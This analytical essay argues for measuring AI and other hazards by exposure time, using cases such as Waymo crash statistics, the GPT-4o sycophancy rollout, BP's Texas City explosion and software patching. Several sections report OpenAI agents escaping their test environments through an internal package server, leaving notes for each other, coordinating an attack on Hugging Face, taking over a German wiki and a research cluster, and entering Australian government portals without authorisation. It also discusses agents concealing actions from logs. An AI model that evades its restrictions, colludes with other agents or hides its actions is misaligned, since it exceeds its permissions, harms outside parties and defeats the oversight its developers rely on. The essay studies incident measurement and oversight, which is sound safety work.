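The risk of death remains uncertain, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to analyse deaths separately. In January 2025, an SUV hit a line of cars behind a stopped Waymo in San Francisco, killing one person. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes this as the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, landed in the path of another car and died, according to Understanding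 AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

With two deaths, the 95% upper bound is 6.3/*n* instead of 3/*n*. That gives 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the national rate of 1.09. If there have been no other deaths, Waymo would have to reach about 580 million miles without another to bring the bound down to the national rate. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so it is adding about 50 million a quarter and could reach 580 million in about a year and a half.

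This comparison is rough and probably unfair to Waymo. The national rate counts each death once and divides the total by the miles driven by all vehicles, while the calculation above counts a death in a six-car pile-up entirely against Waymo, which did not cause the crash. Even with a fairer benchmark, there would be very few deaths to compare.

The calculation also assumes that the system and how people use it stay the same, as Strigini points out while defending Kalra and Paddock's conclusion (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Waymo pools miles from many software releases, and MIT researcher Bryan Reimer says this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about the current cars (interviewed in Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

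Waymo replies that splitting the data by release would leave too few miles for reliable comparisons, but whether it would depends on the outcome being compared. At human rates, 50 million miles would produce about 190 injury crashes and ten serious ones, so a large change in either could be detected in a single quarter. The same mileage would produce only about 0.5 deaths on average, too few for such a comparison.

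### Rates based on a few events

Dividing incident counts by exposure time accounts for differences in exposure, but the resulting rate is still unreliable when there are few incidents. Construction has used such a rate for decades. The "total recordable incident rate" is the number of injuries that need more than first aid, or meet a few other criteria, per 200,000 hours of work, which is about what 100 full-time workers do in a year. Clients often use the rate to choose contractors.

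Suppose a firm with 100 workers has a true rate of 1 injury per 100 workers a year. In a given year, it has a 37% chance of no injuries, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. Its published rate could go from 0 to 2 without any change in safety. After a year with one injury, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from 0.03 to 5.6.

In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell and colleagues found the same problem in 17 years of injury records. They concluded that 96% to 98% of the variation in companies' injury rates was random, so a manager who earns a bonus for a good year may be rewarded for luck. They also found no discernible link between a company's injury rate and its deaths.

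The invoice company has the same problem. Its incident rate doubled between April and June, but each month's rate was based on only three wrong payments. If the true rate had not changed, there would still have been about a 32% chance of at least three of the six incidents falling in June, so the doubling is weak evidence that the true rate rose.

Exposure time does not have this weakness. If the company's logs are complete, the fall from 72,000 to 36,000 agent-hours in June is a direct measurement rather than an estimate from a handful of events. This is useful for a dashboard that managers read every month, but the figure is precise only as a measure of exposure.

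### Low injury rates at a dangerous refinery

Even a precise rate can mislead if it measures the wrong kind of event. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP then set up an independent panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five US refineries.

The Baker Panel reported in 2007 that BP had treated declining injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases, and that this had given it a false sense of confidence. Injury rates mostly reflect more ordinary accidents, such as falls and strained backs, which a refinery can reduce while its pressure vessels and alarms deteriorate.

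BP had better warnings. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that the vent stack involved had released flammable vapour at least eight times between 1994 and 2004. Those near misses were the same kind of event as the disaster, unlike a fall from a ladder. The people who died were in or near temporary trailers close to the unit, so even before anyone was hurt, BP could also have tracked how many hours people spent there.

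Waymo's freeway driving is a milder example. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Sataua. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California called this an "imminent hazard" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, although there had been no injuries or collisions.

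Waymo's low injury rate does not contradict that decision, because its published comparison covers only surface streets. The state was responding to a known fault that had persisted despite Waymo's attempts to fix it earlier in the year, and the freeway injury rate would have risen only after people were hurt.

An earlier incident shows that a hazard can last for some time before it causes harm. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto the same freeway, where it stopped in the right lane. According to Understanding AI, four vehicles got around it safely over the next two minutes and 18 seconds. Then an SUV swerved into a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In March 2026, another Waymo blocked a freeway on-ramp in Miami for 45 minutes, about 20 times as long, without causing a crash.

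An incident count would include the first case and omit the second. Waymo's published crash rates omit both, because the pickup never touched the Waymo and the comparison excludes freeways. A record of the minutes cars spend stopped in dangerous places would include both and give more weight to the Miami case.

### Severe harms that have not happened yet

The case for measuring exposure time is strongest for the worst AI harms, such as an agent helping to cause a mass-casualty attack. A company can record and reduce exposure time from the first day of deployment, without waiting for enough incidents to calculate a rate.

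The opposing argument is that the company cannot decide from hours alone how much to spend on reducing them. It may have 100,000 agent-hours of access to a payment system and 1,000 to a laboratory's ordering system. To decide which to tackle first, it needs a rough estimate of the hazard rate and severity for each. Without incidents, it has to estimate the rate from tests, models or expert judgement.

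Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations provide evidence about deaths without waiting for them to occur, but they cover only crashes that people have already had, so they might never include a robotaxi that stops on a freeway because of a routing error.

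Expert judgement can also reduce the amount of clean running that a safety claim needs. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) combines miles driven with engineers' confidence, before any driving, that the car meets its design goal. Suppose they are 90% sure that its death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above the human rate. They want to be 95% sure that the car is no worse than people, so the odds must rise from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. The distance they need without a death is

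ln(19/9) / (0.99 × 0.0000000109) ≈ 69 million miles

which is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the engineers were only 50% sure at the start, they would need about 273 million miles, so their judgement would save almost nothing.

The saving therefore depends on how sound the judgement behind it is. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, think expert judgement will remain unavoidable, because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Even a small doubt can greatly raise the worst-case chance of failure. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a safeguard fails at most once in 1,000 uses. In the worst case, it fails once in 1,000 uses if the expert is right and every time if the expert is wrong. The overall chance of failure is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, which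 is 11 times the expert's limit of 0.1%.

For severe AI harms, experts may disagree by much more than that. Suppose their estimates for deployment A range from one severe incident per million agent-hours to one per 100 million. A runs for about 1.7 million agent-hours a year, so they would expect between 0.017 and 1.7 severe incidents a year. Better exposure records would hardly narrow that range, but halving A's agent-hours would halve both ends if the risk per hour stayed the same.

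## Whether the start and end of exposure can be observed

Before a company can halve its agent-hours, it has to count them. For every window of exposure, it needs to know when the hazard became active and when it ended everywhere. For a payment permission, the company's access system should hold both dates, because somebody has to grant and revoke the permission. A dangerous model behaviour is harder to date because nobody decides to switch it on, so investigators have to work out the dates afterwards from release notes, security alerts and transcripts.

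### A bad update and an image editor

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives unusually clear dates. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

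The window was therefore about five days long, but the update reached users gradually and left gradually. If the rollout and the rollback each took one day at a steady pace, starting at noon, the exposure was

0.5 + 3 + 0.5 = 4 days of full use

and about one of those four days came after Sunday night's change. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the total was at most two billion person-days. The true figure must be lower, because many weekly users don't open ChatGPT every day. OpenAI could do better by counting conversations with the updated model.

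An incident database might give the update one entry, and would still do so if OpenAI had taken five weeks to withdraw it. Exposure time would distinguish the two cases, but OpenAI would not have learned of the problem any sooner by measuring it. The company's tests had generally looked good, none of its pre-launch checks measured sycophancy, and it went ahead although some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The start date was in the release log all along, but nobody had a reason to look it up until the weekend.

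Grok's image editing had a less clear end. In late December 2025, the social network X gave users a one-click way to edit pictures on the site with Grok, its chatbot, and many used it to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and announced further blocks on 14 January, but Reuters reporters were still getting such images from Grok later that month.

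Exposure could be counted as ending on 9 January for most users, on 14 January for everyone, or not in January. Time is also a poor unit for this hazard, because an editing button causes harm only when someone uses it. X could have counted the images from the first day, which would have been more informative than either the hours of exposure or a single database entry.

### Agents that got online without permission

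The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been bypassing their restrictions for weeks. Many of OpenAI's training and test environments had no internet access, but agents could install software packages through an internal server called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents on that server on 12 May, and an agent used the server to reach the internet on 26 May. Heavy traffic from agents took the server down on 4 July. OpenAI had rebuilt it by 8 July, and agents were back online the same day. By 11 July they were running code on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July.

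If the hazard is unintended internet access, there were two windows of exposure, one of 39 days (26 May to 4 July) and one of 11 days (8 to 19 July), assuming the route stayed usable throughout each. A dashboard that marked the hazard as closed when engineers finished the repair would have been wrong within a day.

The detection date is also hard to fix. An internal team noticed message-board activity and disallowed internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced a 27 June monitoring alert to agents using the message board and decided the test could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the server went down, but the managers in charge did not know about the message board. Only the alert of 19 July led them to the whole story. Counting from 26 May, detection took a few days, 32 days, 40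 days or 54 days, depending on whether it means noticing something odd or understanding it.

The public incident count stayed at zero until 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its models were responsible. The count then rose by one, although Redwood Research investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack.

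A count of permission-hours would also have missed the exposure in June. The agents were online without permission to use the internet, so a log of permissions would have shown zero hours of internet access. To measure this hazard, OpenAI would have needed to log the traffic leaving its test environments and compare it with what the agents were supposed to reach.

### The Australian portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI research agent working on a question about medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* dates the event to 18 June, its detection by OpenAI to 11 August (54 days after the event) and its disclosure to 24 September (98 days after the event).

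The second figure, 98 days, is probably one day too high. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the event at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in California. The disclosure date is Australian, so the count seems to run from a Californian date to an Australian one. In Australian time, the 97 days divide as follows.

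| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Event to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Internal record to email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email to public announcement | 10 to 24 September | 14 |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. OpenAI has since apologised. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company waited because it wanted to investigate and give a full account.

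A legal deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. A 72-hour limit like New York's would have cut OpenAI's 29 days to three, but it would not have changed the 54 days before detection. The Australian government has accepted a recommendation to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). That time limit would also begin only when a company knows it has something to report.

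It is also unclear whether this was a hack. OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. But *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) describes archived copies of the site whose code directed visitors to an address that needed no login. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs when the article appeared in late September.

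The dispute matters a great deal to someone counting incidents, who has to decide whether to add one. For exposure time, it affects which hazard to measure. On OpenAI's side, the hazard was research agents with live internet access and without the usual safeguards. OpenAI later blocked live access in those research environments, so it should be able to find when that exposure began and ended. It could have counted those agent-hours in June without knowing that the portal existed. On the government's side, the hazard was an unprotected address. That exposure began when someone published that version of the site, before the agent visited, and web archives might help to date it.

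The public incident count for Australia was zero all summer. It then rose in steps as OpenAI's access to sites of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department became public. OpenAI judged a fourth case, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, too minor for its disclosure rules. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) added another agency on 2 October.

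### How late the counts were

Bouke's audit lists 22 agent incidents and gives the months of both the event and its disclosure for 19 of them. The median gap between event and disclosure is three months, and the longest is 11. Seven of the events date from May 2026, counting the start of the Hugging Face case. The table shows how many of those seven had been disclosed as the year went on.

| By the end of | Known incidents from May 2026 |
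|---|---|
| May | 1 |
| June | 1 |
| July | 3 |
| August | 4 |
| September | 7 |

May would have looked quiet on a dashboard read in June because some incidents were reported late. In one of them, a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story, and that employees had known for weeks. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had regarded the incident as another example of misbehaviour it had already described in its research, and said that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting such cases.

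The typical delay is probably longer than three months, because the slowest disclosures are the most likely to be missing from the audit's list. The search ended on 26 September 2026, so the list cannot include an incident from May that somebody discloses in December.

### Windows that are still open

Windows of exposure have the same problem. Suppose a company reviews ten payment permissions, each held by one agent. Six have ended, after 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 40 days. The other four are still active, after 8, 30, 60 and 90 days. The six closed windows lasted 13 days on average. A manager who reports that as the typical duration leaves out the four open windows, which account for 188 of the 267 agent-days so far, or 70%.

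We can calculate total exposure to date by adding up all the time so far, whether or not each permission has ended. Estimating how long permissions usually last is harder, because the four open windows are censored. We know one of them has lasted at least 90 days, but not when it will end.

The standard solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Each time a window closes, the analyst calculates what share of the windows still under observation stayed open that day, and multiplies the shares together.

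| Day | Open and under observation | Closed | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 31% |

Between day 5 and day 10, the number of permissions under observation drops from eight to six. One drops out because its window closed, and the other because it is only eight days old and has not been observed at day 10. The second still counts in the first three rows. On day 10, five of the remaining six survive, so the estimate is 70% × 5/6 = 58%.

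The share falls below half on day 20, so the estimated median is 20 days, compared with 7.5 for the closed windows alone. Even if every remaining permission ended on day 90, the average, calculated from the area under the curve, would be about 39 days, three times the manager's figure. The true average could be much higher, since an estimated 31% of permissions last more than 40 days and the oldest have not yet ended.

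Ten windows are far too few for a precise estimate. The method also assumes that windows drop out of observation for reasons unrelated to how long they will last. An audit on a fixed date meets this assumption. The assumption fails if a company loses track of an agent's permissions when the engineer who set them up leaves, because permissions without an owner are likely to be the ones that nobody revokes.

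Nightly snapshots distort durations in the other direction, making them look too long. If 90% of a company's permissions last one day and 10% last 100 days, the average is 10.9 days. Yet on a typical night about 92% of the active permissions are the long ones, because they last more nights. A manager who averaged the durations of the permissions in the snapshots would get about 92 days, though the snapshots still give a good estimate of total agent-hours.

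### Time to contain and patch half-life

*SoK* measures time to contain from the start of an incident, which can also be hard to date, as the recent cases show. It avoids this problem by using drills, in which testers set off a harmless incident, such as an agent stuck in a loop, and time how long an operator or an automatic kill switch takes to stop it. They report the median and the slowest cases. A company can repeat a drill as often as it likes, but the results may make it look better prepared than it is. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the delay came from the decision to carry on, which a drill that tested only the alarm would have missed.

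The portal case has no time to containment. The agent seems to have finished within about an hour, and OpenAI found no sign of continuing access, so there was nothing left to stop when staff discovered the incident 54 days later. For the GPT-4o update, time to containment is three days if Sunday's new instructions count as containment and five if only the rollback counts.

Patch half-life, the time until half the vulnerable deployments are fixed, suits hazards spread across many separately run systems. It is less useful where one company controls every copy. If OpenAI's rollback went at a steady pace, half the traffic was back on the old version after 12 hours and the rest after 24.

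### Hazards that come to light late

People sometimes discover what a model can do long after its release. Suppose that 1,000 companies deploy a model on 1 January, and on 1 October a researcher finds that it will help anyone forge invoices on request. The dashboard then has to add 273,000 deployment-days to its history, although nothing about the model changed that day. It should show the old and new figures side by side, or readers will mistake the revision for a sudden increase in risk.

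If the forgery works only with a newly invented prompt, one could also argue for counting exposure from October. This is another reason to report exposure time before and after such a discovery separately.

When a behaviour appears at some unknown point between updates, regular testing can narrow down when it began. If a model passed a test on 1 March and failed it on 1 June, the behaviour began within those 92 days, and half the interval is a reasonable estimate of the exposure, as it was for the silent valve faults. This works only if the earlier test could have caught the problem. A model that was already misbehaving would have passed OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic update.

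Records can also be deleted before anyone looks for them. OpenAI found the portal case through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, the entry for 19 June would have been gone by 12 August, and perhaps nobody would have learned of the event. GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data frontier developers must preserve, and that they require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its developer.

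Outside investigators see even less. METR (2026) states that OpenAI set the period covered by METR's independent review of the Hugging Face case as 26 June to 13 July. Agents first reached the internet a month before that period began, and they gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters six days after it ended. Those dates may have been adequate for studying why the agents misbehaved, which was METR's aim, but anyone measuring the episode's length from the same transcripts would have missed both its start and its end.

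Even complete activity logs may not show when exposure starts and ends. The logs that *SoK* describes contain the time, type and cost of each action, along with any policy decision. An analyst can use them to see when an agent used a permission, but they don't record unused permissions. Bouke points out another gap, which arises when agents conceal what they do, because harmful actions are then more likely to be missing from the log.

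### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can no longer end the exposure. If the sycophantic GPT-4o update had been an open-weight release, OpenAI could have taken down the download page after five days but could not have removed the copies people already had. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls this "irreversible release" and lists stronger safeguards for it among the gaps that regulators need to fill.

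Statistical methods cannot supply the missing end date for open-weight models. In a Kaplan-Meier table, the number of closed exposure windows would be zero in every row, and the estimated share still open would stay at 100%. An analyst can conclude only that the exposure has lasted at least as long as the time since release. The patch half-life may not exist either, since more than half of the owners might never install a corrected version. Download figures also do not give the number of running copies.

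Adding open-weight models to a company's total exposure time would mix a measurement with a guess. It would be better to list them separately, with a release date and no end date. Firms that host an open-weight model for customers know when they started and stopped offering it, so they could report that part of the exposure as they would for any other model.

Exposure to some narrower hazards, such as a particular combination of model and weakness, can still end while the model remains in circulation. The agents in the Hugging Face case depended on flaws in Artifactory, which OpenAI reported to the vendor. Once an operator has installed a fix for those flaws, no copy of any model can use them on that server. The person who installs such a fix will often be the potential victim.

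### What to write down

Most of the uncertainty in these cases comes from missing dates that somebody could have recorded at the time. A permission log would need the following fields.

| Field in a permission log | Reason |
|---|---|
| Agent, model version and exact permission, with any limit | Analysts can separate hazards of different severity |
| Time granted, and time access stopped working everywhere | A request to revoke access may take effect late |
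| Pauses, and changes to safeguards | One long window may really be several |
| Last date on which someone confirmed the entry | Lost records then look different from closed windows |
| Access found in network traffic but never granted | The Hugging Face agents were online without permission |

Incident reports need more dates than they usually include. The laws in California and New York mainly cover the event itself, and three incidents in Bouke's audit have no event date more precise than the year.

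| Field in an incident report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Start of the hazard, separate from start of the event | The portal's open address may have long predated the agent's visit |
| First alert, and first correct diagnosis | These were weeks apart at OpenAI |
| Containment, and removal of the hazard everywhere | The GPT-4o fix came two days before the rollback ended |
| Notice to those affected, and public disclosure | Deadlines can shorten only these delays |
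| Number of systems or people exposed, by day | One incident can involve one agent or 700 |
| Whether the hazard was still active on the report date | Analysts can treat the window as censored |

Each date should come with its time zone and the evidence for it, such as a server log or an employee's memory. If nobody knows the date, the report should give the earliest and latest it could have been. For the unintended internet access at OpenAI, 26 May is the earliest date in the published timeline, but an earlier date could still turn up in an older log.

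## Whether shortening exposure reduces harm

Cutting agent-hours prevents harm only if incidents would have happened in the hours a company removes. No published study appears to test this for AI agents in real use. The closest evidence comes from computer security, where governments and companies have spent years trying to shorten the time software flaws remain unfixed.

### Deadlines for exploited flaws

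When CISA opened its catalogue of exploited flaws in 2021, it also issued a directive, BOD 22-01, that gave civilian federal agencies a deadline to fix each one. Deadlines ranged from one week to six months, according to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that there was no penalty for missing a deadline.

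In *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley report that the share of listed flaws exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies, which had to meet deadlines for fixing them. It fell by 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but were not bound by the deadlines. If the share at federal agencies would have fallen by 31% without the deadlines, the deadlines reduced it by a further 59% (1 − 0.28/0.69). This estimate is rough because the two groups differ in other ways and CISA was assessing its own policy.

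Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, found that organisations fixed critical flaws on the list 2.6 times as fast as other critical flaws, but found almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. The Record reports that organisations fixed listed flaws used in ransomware attacks 2.5 times as fast as other listed flaws. Some of this faster fixing would have happened without a list, since vendors and journalists also press people to fix flaws that criminals are using.

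The progress has since partly reversed. The more than 13,000 organisations Verizon studied fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 to 43 days. Qualys, a security company that supplied data to Verizon, tracked each listed flaw on each system as a separate instance. The table uses figures from *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026).

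| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of listed flaws | 296 million | 527 million |
| Median time from detection to repair | 9 days | 9 days |
| Share still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |
| Instances still open after 28 days | about 80 million | 184 million |

A dashboard that tracked only the median repair time would have shown no change even as the four-week backlog more than doubled. If the share still open had stayed at 27%, the backlog would still have grown to about 142 million because there were many more instances to fix. Abbasi concludes that manual repair has reached its limit and that companies need automated repair, which Qualys sells.

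CISA (2026) has replaced the old directive with BOD 26-04, which speeds up urgent repairs and lets agencies postpone others. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* that the most dangerous flaws have a three-day deadline, while some low-risk ones can wait until a system's next major upgrade. After fixing the worst flaws, agencies must check whether an attacker has already got in, because a repair rarely removes an intruder. Exposure to the flaw can therefore end while the intruder still has access.

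Short deadlines are already in use. In late October 2026, CISA gave federal agencies until Thursday of the same week to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). But agencies do not have to meet the new deadlines in every case until about 7 December 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

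### Whether faster repair prevents break-ins

These figures measure how fast organisations fix flaws, not how often attackers get in. Software flaws accounted for 31% of the security incidents in Verizon's latest report and stolen passwords for 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). This doesn't show that deadlines failed, because the number of flaws was also growing and there might have been more break-ins without the deadlines.

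A 2022 study by Giorgio Di Tizio, Michele Armellini and Fabio Massacci comes closer to an answer. They collected 350 hacking campaigns by 86 sophisticated groups between 2008 and 2020, and worked out which would have succeeded against companies that updated at different speeds. Compared with updating immediately, waiting a month to install updates multiplied the odds of a break-in by 4.9, and waiting three months by 9.1. Between 14% and 33% of the campaigns would still have succeeded against a company that always updated immediately.

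The same study found that a company could install only the updates that fixed publicly known flaws, about 12% of the total, and face about the same odds of being compromised as one that installed every update. Shortening exposure helped a great deal, but nearly all the benefit came from closing a small share of the exposure windows. The calculation assumes that attackers would not have changed their methods if their targets had updated faster.

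Faster attacks leave less time for repairs to help. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) examined 1,632 exploited flaws in a European catalogue, grouped by year of publication. The share exploited by the day of disclosure and the share exploited within a week both rose from near zero to between 30% and 68%. A repair deadline cannot prevent attacks that begin before a repair exists. The paper covers only exploited flaws, so it does not show how likely a typical flaw is to be exploited.

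Publishing a patch can also increase the danger for anyone who has not installed it. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that hackers are getting better at using AI to work out from patches how to attack the flaws being fixed. If a vendor publishes a patch a month sooner but customers take just as long to install it, total exposure falls by less than it appears to in the vendor's own figures, and the remaining hours of exposure may be more dangerous.

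There can be little time to fix flaws after they are published. On 8 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck published the first of two batches of flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical-records system. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers hit VulnCheck's decoy systems the next day, and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws over 23 days. None of these flaws was on CISA's list, so a clinic that fixed only listed flaws would have left them all open.

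### Most flaws are never exploited

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November, and that VulnCheck says attackers exploit a steady share of about 1.4%. A company that fixed flaws at random would therefore fix about 70 for every one that attackers exploit, so most of the reduction in exposure time would prevent no attacks.

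Even if attackers use a steady share of flaws, the danger can grow because the total number of flaws can grow. By another count, there were 48,150 flaws in 2025, and 1.4% of that is about 670. The same share of this year's flaws is about 1,400. The final number will probably be higher, because attackers sometimes take more than a year to use a flaw and have had less than a year to use this year's.

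Removing exposure that turns out to be harmless can still be worthwhile, since nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose. But the order in which a company fixes flaws matters a great deal. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) cites research showing that companies fix about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. If 1.4% of the flaws were dangerous and a company knew which, it could fix them all with less than a tenth of its monthly capacity. If it chose flaws at random, it would fix only about 15.5% of the dangerous ones that month.

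Lists of known attacks provide only part of that knowledge. The same paper found almost 8,000 flaws with signs of exploitation in December 2022, and calculated that fixing everything on CISA's list would have covered 5.9% of them. Counts also depend on how exploitation is defined. Google counted 141 flaws that were disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, a small fraction of the number VulnCheck's percentage implies.

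*Some Vulnerabilities Are Different Than Others* (2014), by Kartik Nayak and colleagues, proposed measures based on actual attacks. One is the exploitation ratio, the share of a product's known flaws that attackers use. Another, the "exercised attack surface", reflects how many of a computer's flaws attackers try to exploit in a given month. Using Symantec's records from Windows computers, the researchers found that attackers had exploited 15% of the known flaws in the products studied, and no more than 35% in any one product. The overall share is far above 1.4%, probably because the researchers chose very widely used software such as Windows and Adobe Reader.

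Computers that were upgraded quickly tended to have a smaller exercised attack surface, which supports shortening exposure, although their owners may also have been more careful in other ways. Attacks are also spread very unevenly across flaws. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) cites a study of fewer than 20 zero-day flaws in which two accounted for two million attacks and the others for almost none.

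An AI dashboard could separately report the hours in which someone tried to misuse a permission, for example by sending an agent hidden instructions. Attempts are more common than successful attacks, so this figure would become informative sooner than an incident count. It would still be zero for a danger that nobody had tried to exploit yet.

### The backlog of AI-found flaws

AI has made it much easier to find software flaws than to fix them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses its Claude models to search important software for security flaws. Anthropic reports some of them to open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers.

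The first figure, 217, undercounts repairs. Anthropic (2026) says that maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had disclosed by 2 November. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Glasswing* that the 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered the report. On Anthropic's figures, 12% were fixed and about 4,460 were still open.

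Checking is also slow. As of October, Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. When curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published 34 reports from Anthropic, its maintainers rejected 19 because they weren't vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Time spent on false alarms can leave real flaws unfixed for longer.

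So far, the backlog has led to few known attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic (0.45%). But secrecy may not protect the unpublished flaws for long. Between September and November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity thinks that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else will find and fix the flaw first. An attacker with a similar tool could find it too. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in this argument.

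### Passwords and permissions

A company can revoke access at once, but passwords and digital keys often keep working long after they leak. In a 2019 study, Michael Meli, Matthew McNiece and Bradley Reaves searched public code on GitHub for leaked keys and found that 81% were still there about two weeks later. GitGuardian, which sells leak detection, reported in 2025 that 70% of the keys it had found in 2022 still worked.

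Even a large cut in exposure may achieve little against a fast attacker. In 2023, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks described an attacker who used Amazon cloud keys within five minutes of their appearance on GitHub. Suppose a company replaces keys that last 90 days with keys that last one hour, and a key is equally likely to leak at any point in its life. On average, a leaked key then works for 30 minutes instead of 45 days, a 2,160-fold reduction. A thief who needs five minutes still succeeds 92% of the time, because the key fails only if it leaks in its last five minutes. The change does stop a thief who needs a day, who would have succeeded 99% of the time with the 90-day keys.

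Many permissions could be removed without disrupting work. Microsoft, which sells access controls, reported in 2023 that accounts in cloud systems used only 1% of the permissions they were granted. The figure was 4% in Oso and Cyera's study of workers. Removing unused permissions limits what an intruder can reach, but neither figure shows how many break-ins that would prevent.

There is little evidence on whether limiting access to the length of a task reduces harm. In *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), Google engineers estimated that a policy, Zero Touch Prod, could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages they reviewed. The policy stops staff from changing live systems directly and makes them use automated, checked tools or a logged emergency override. It is hard to know how much of the benefit would come from removing permanent access rather than from the checks.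 For AI agents, the main experiment is *CreepScope*, a small test of expiring permissions.

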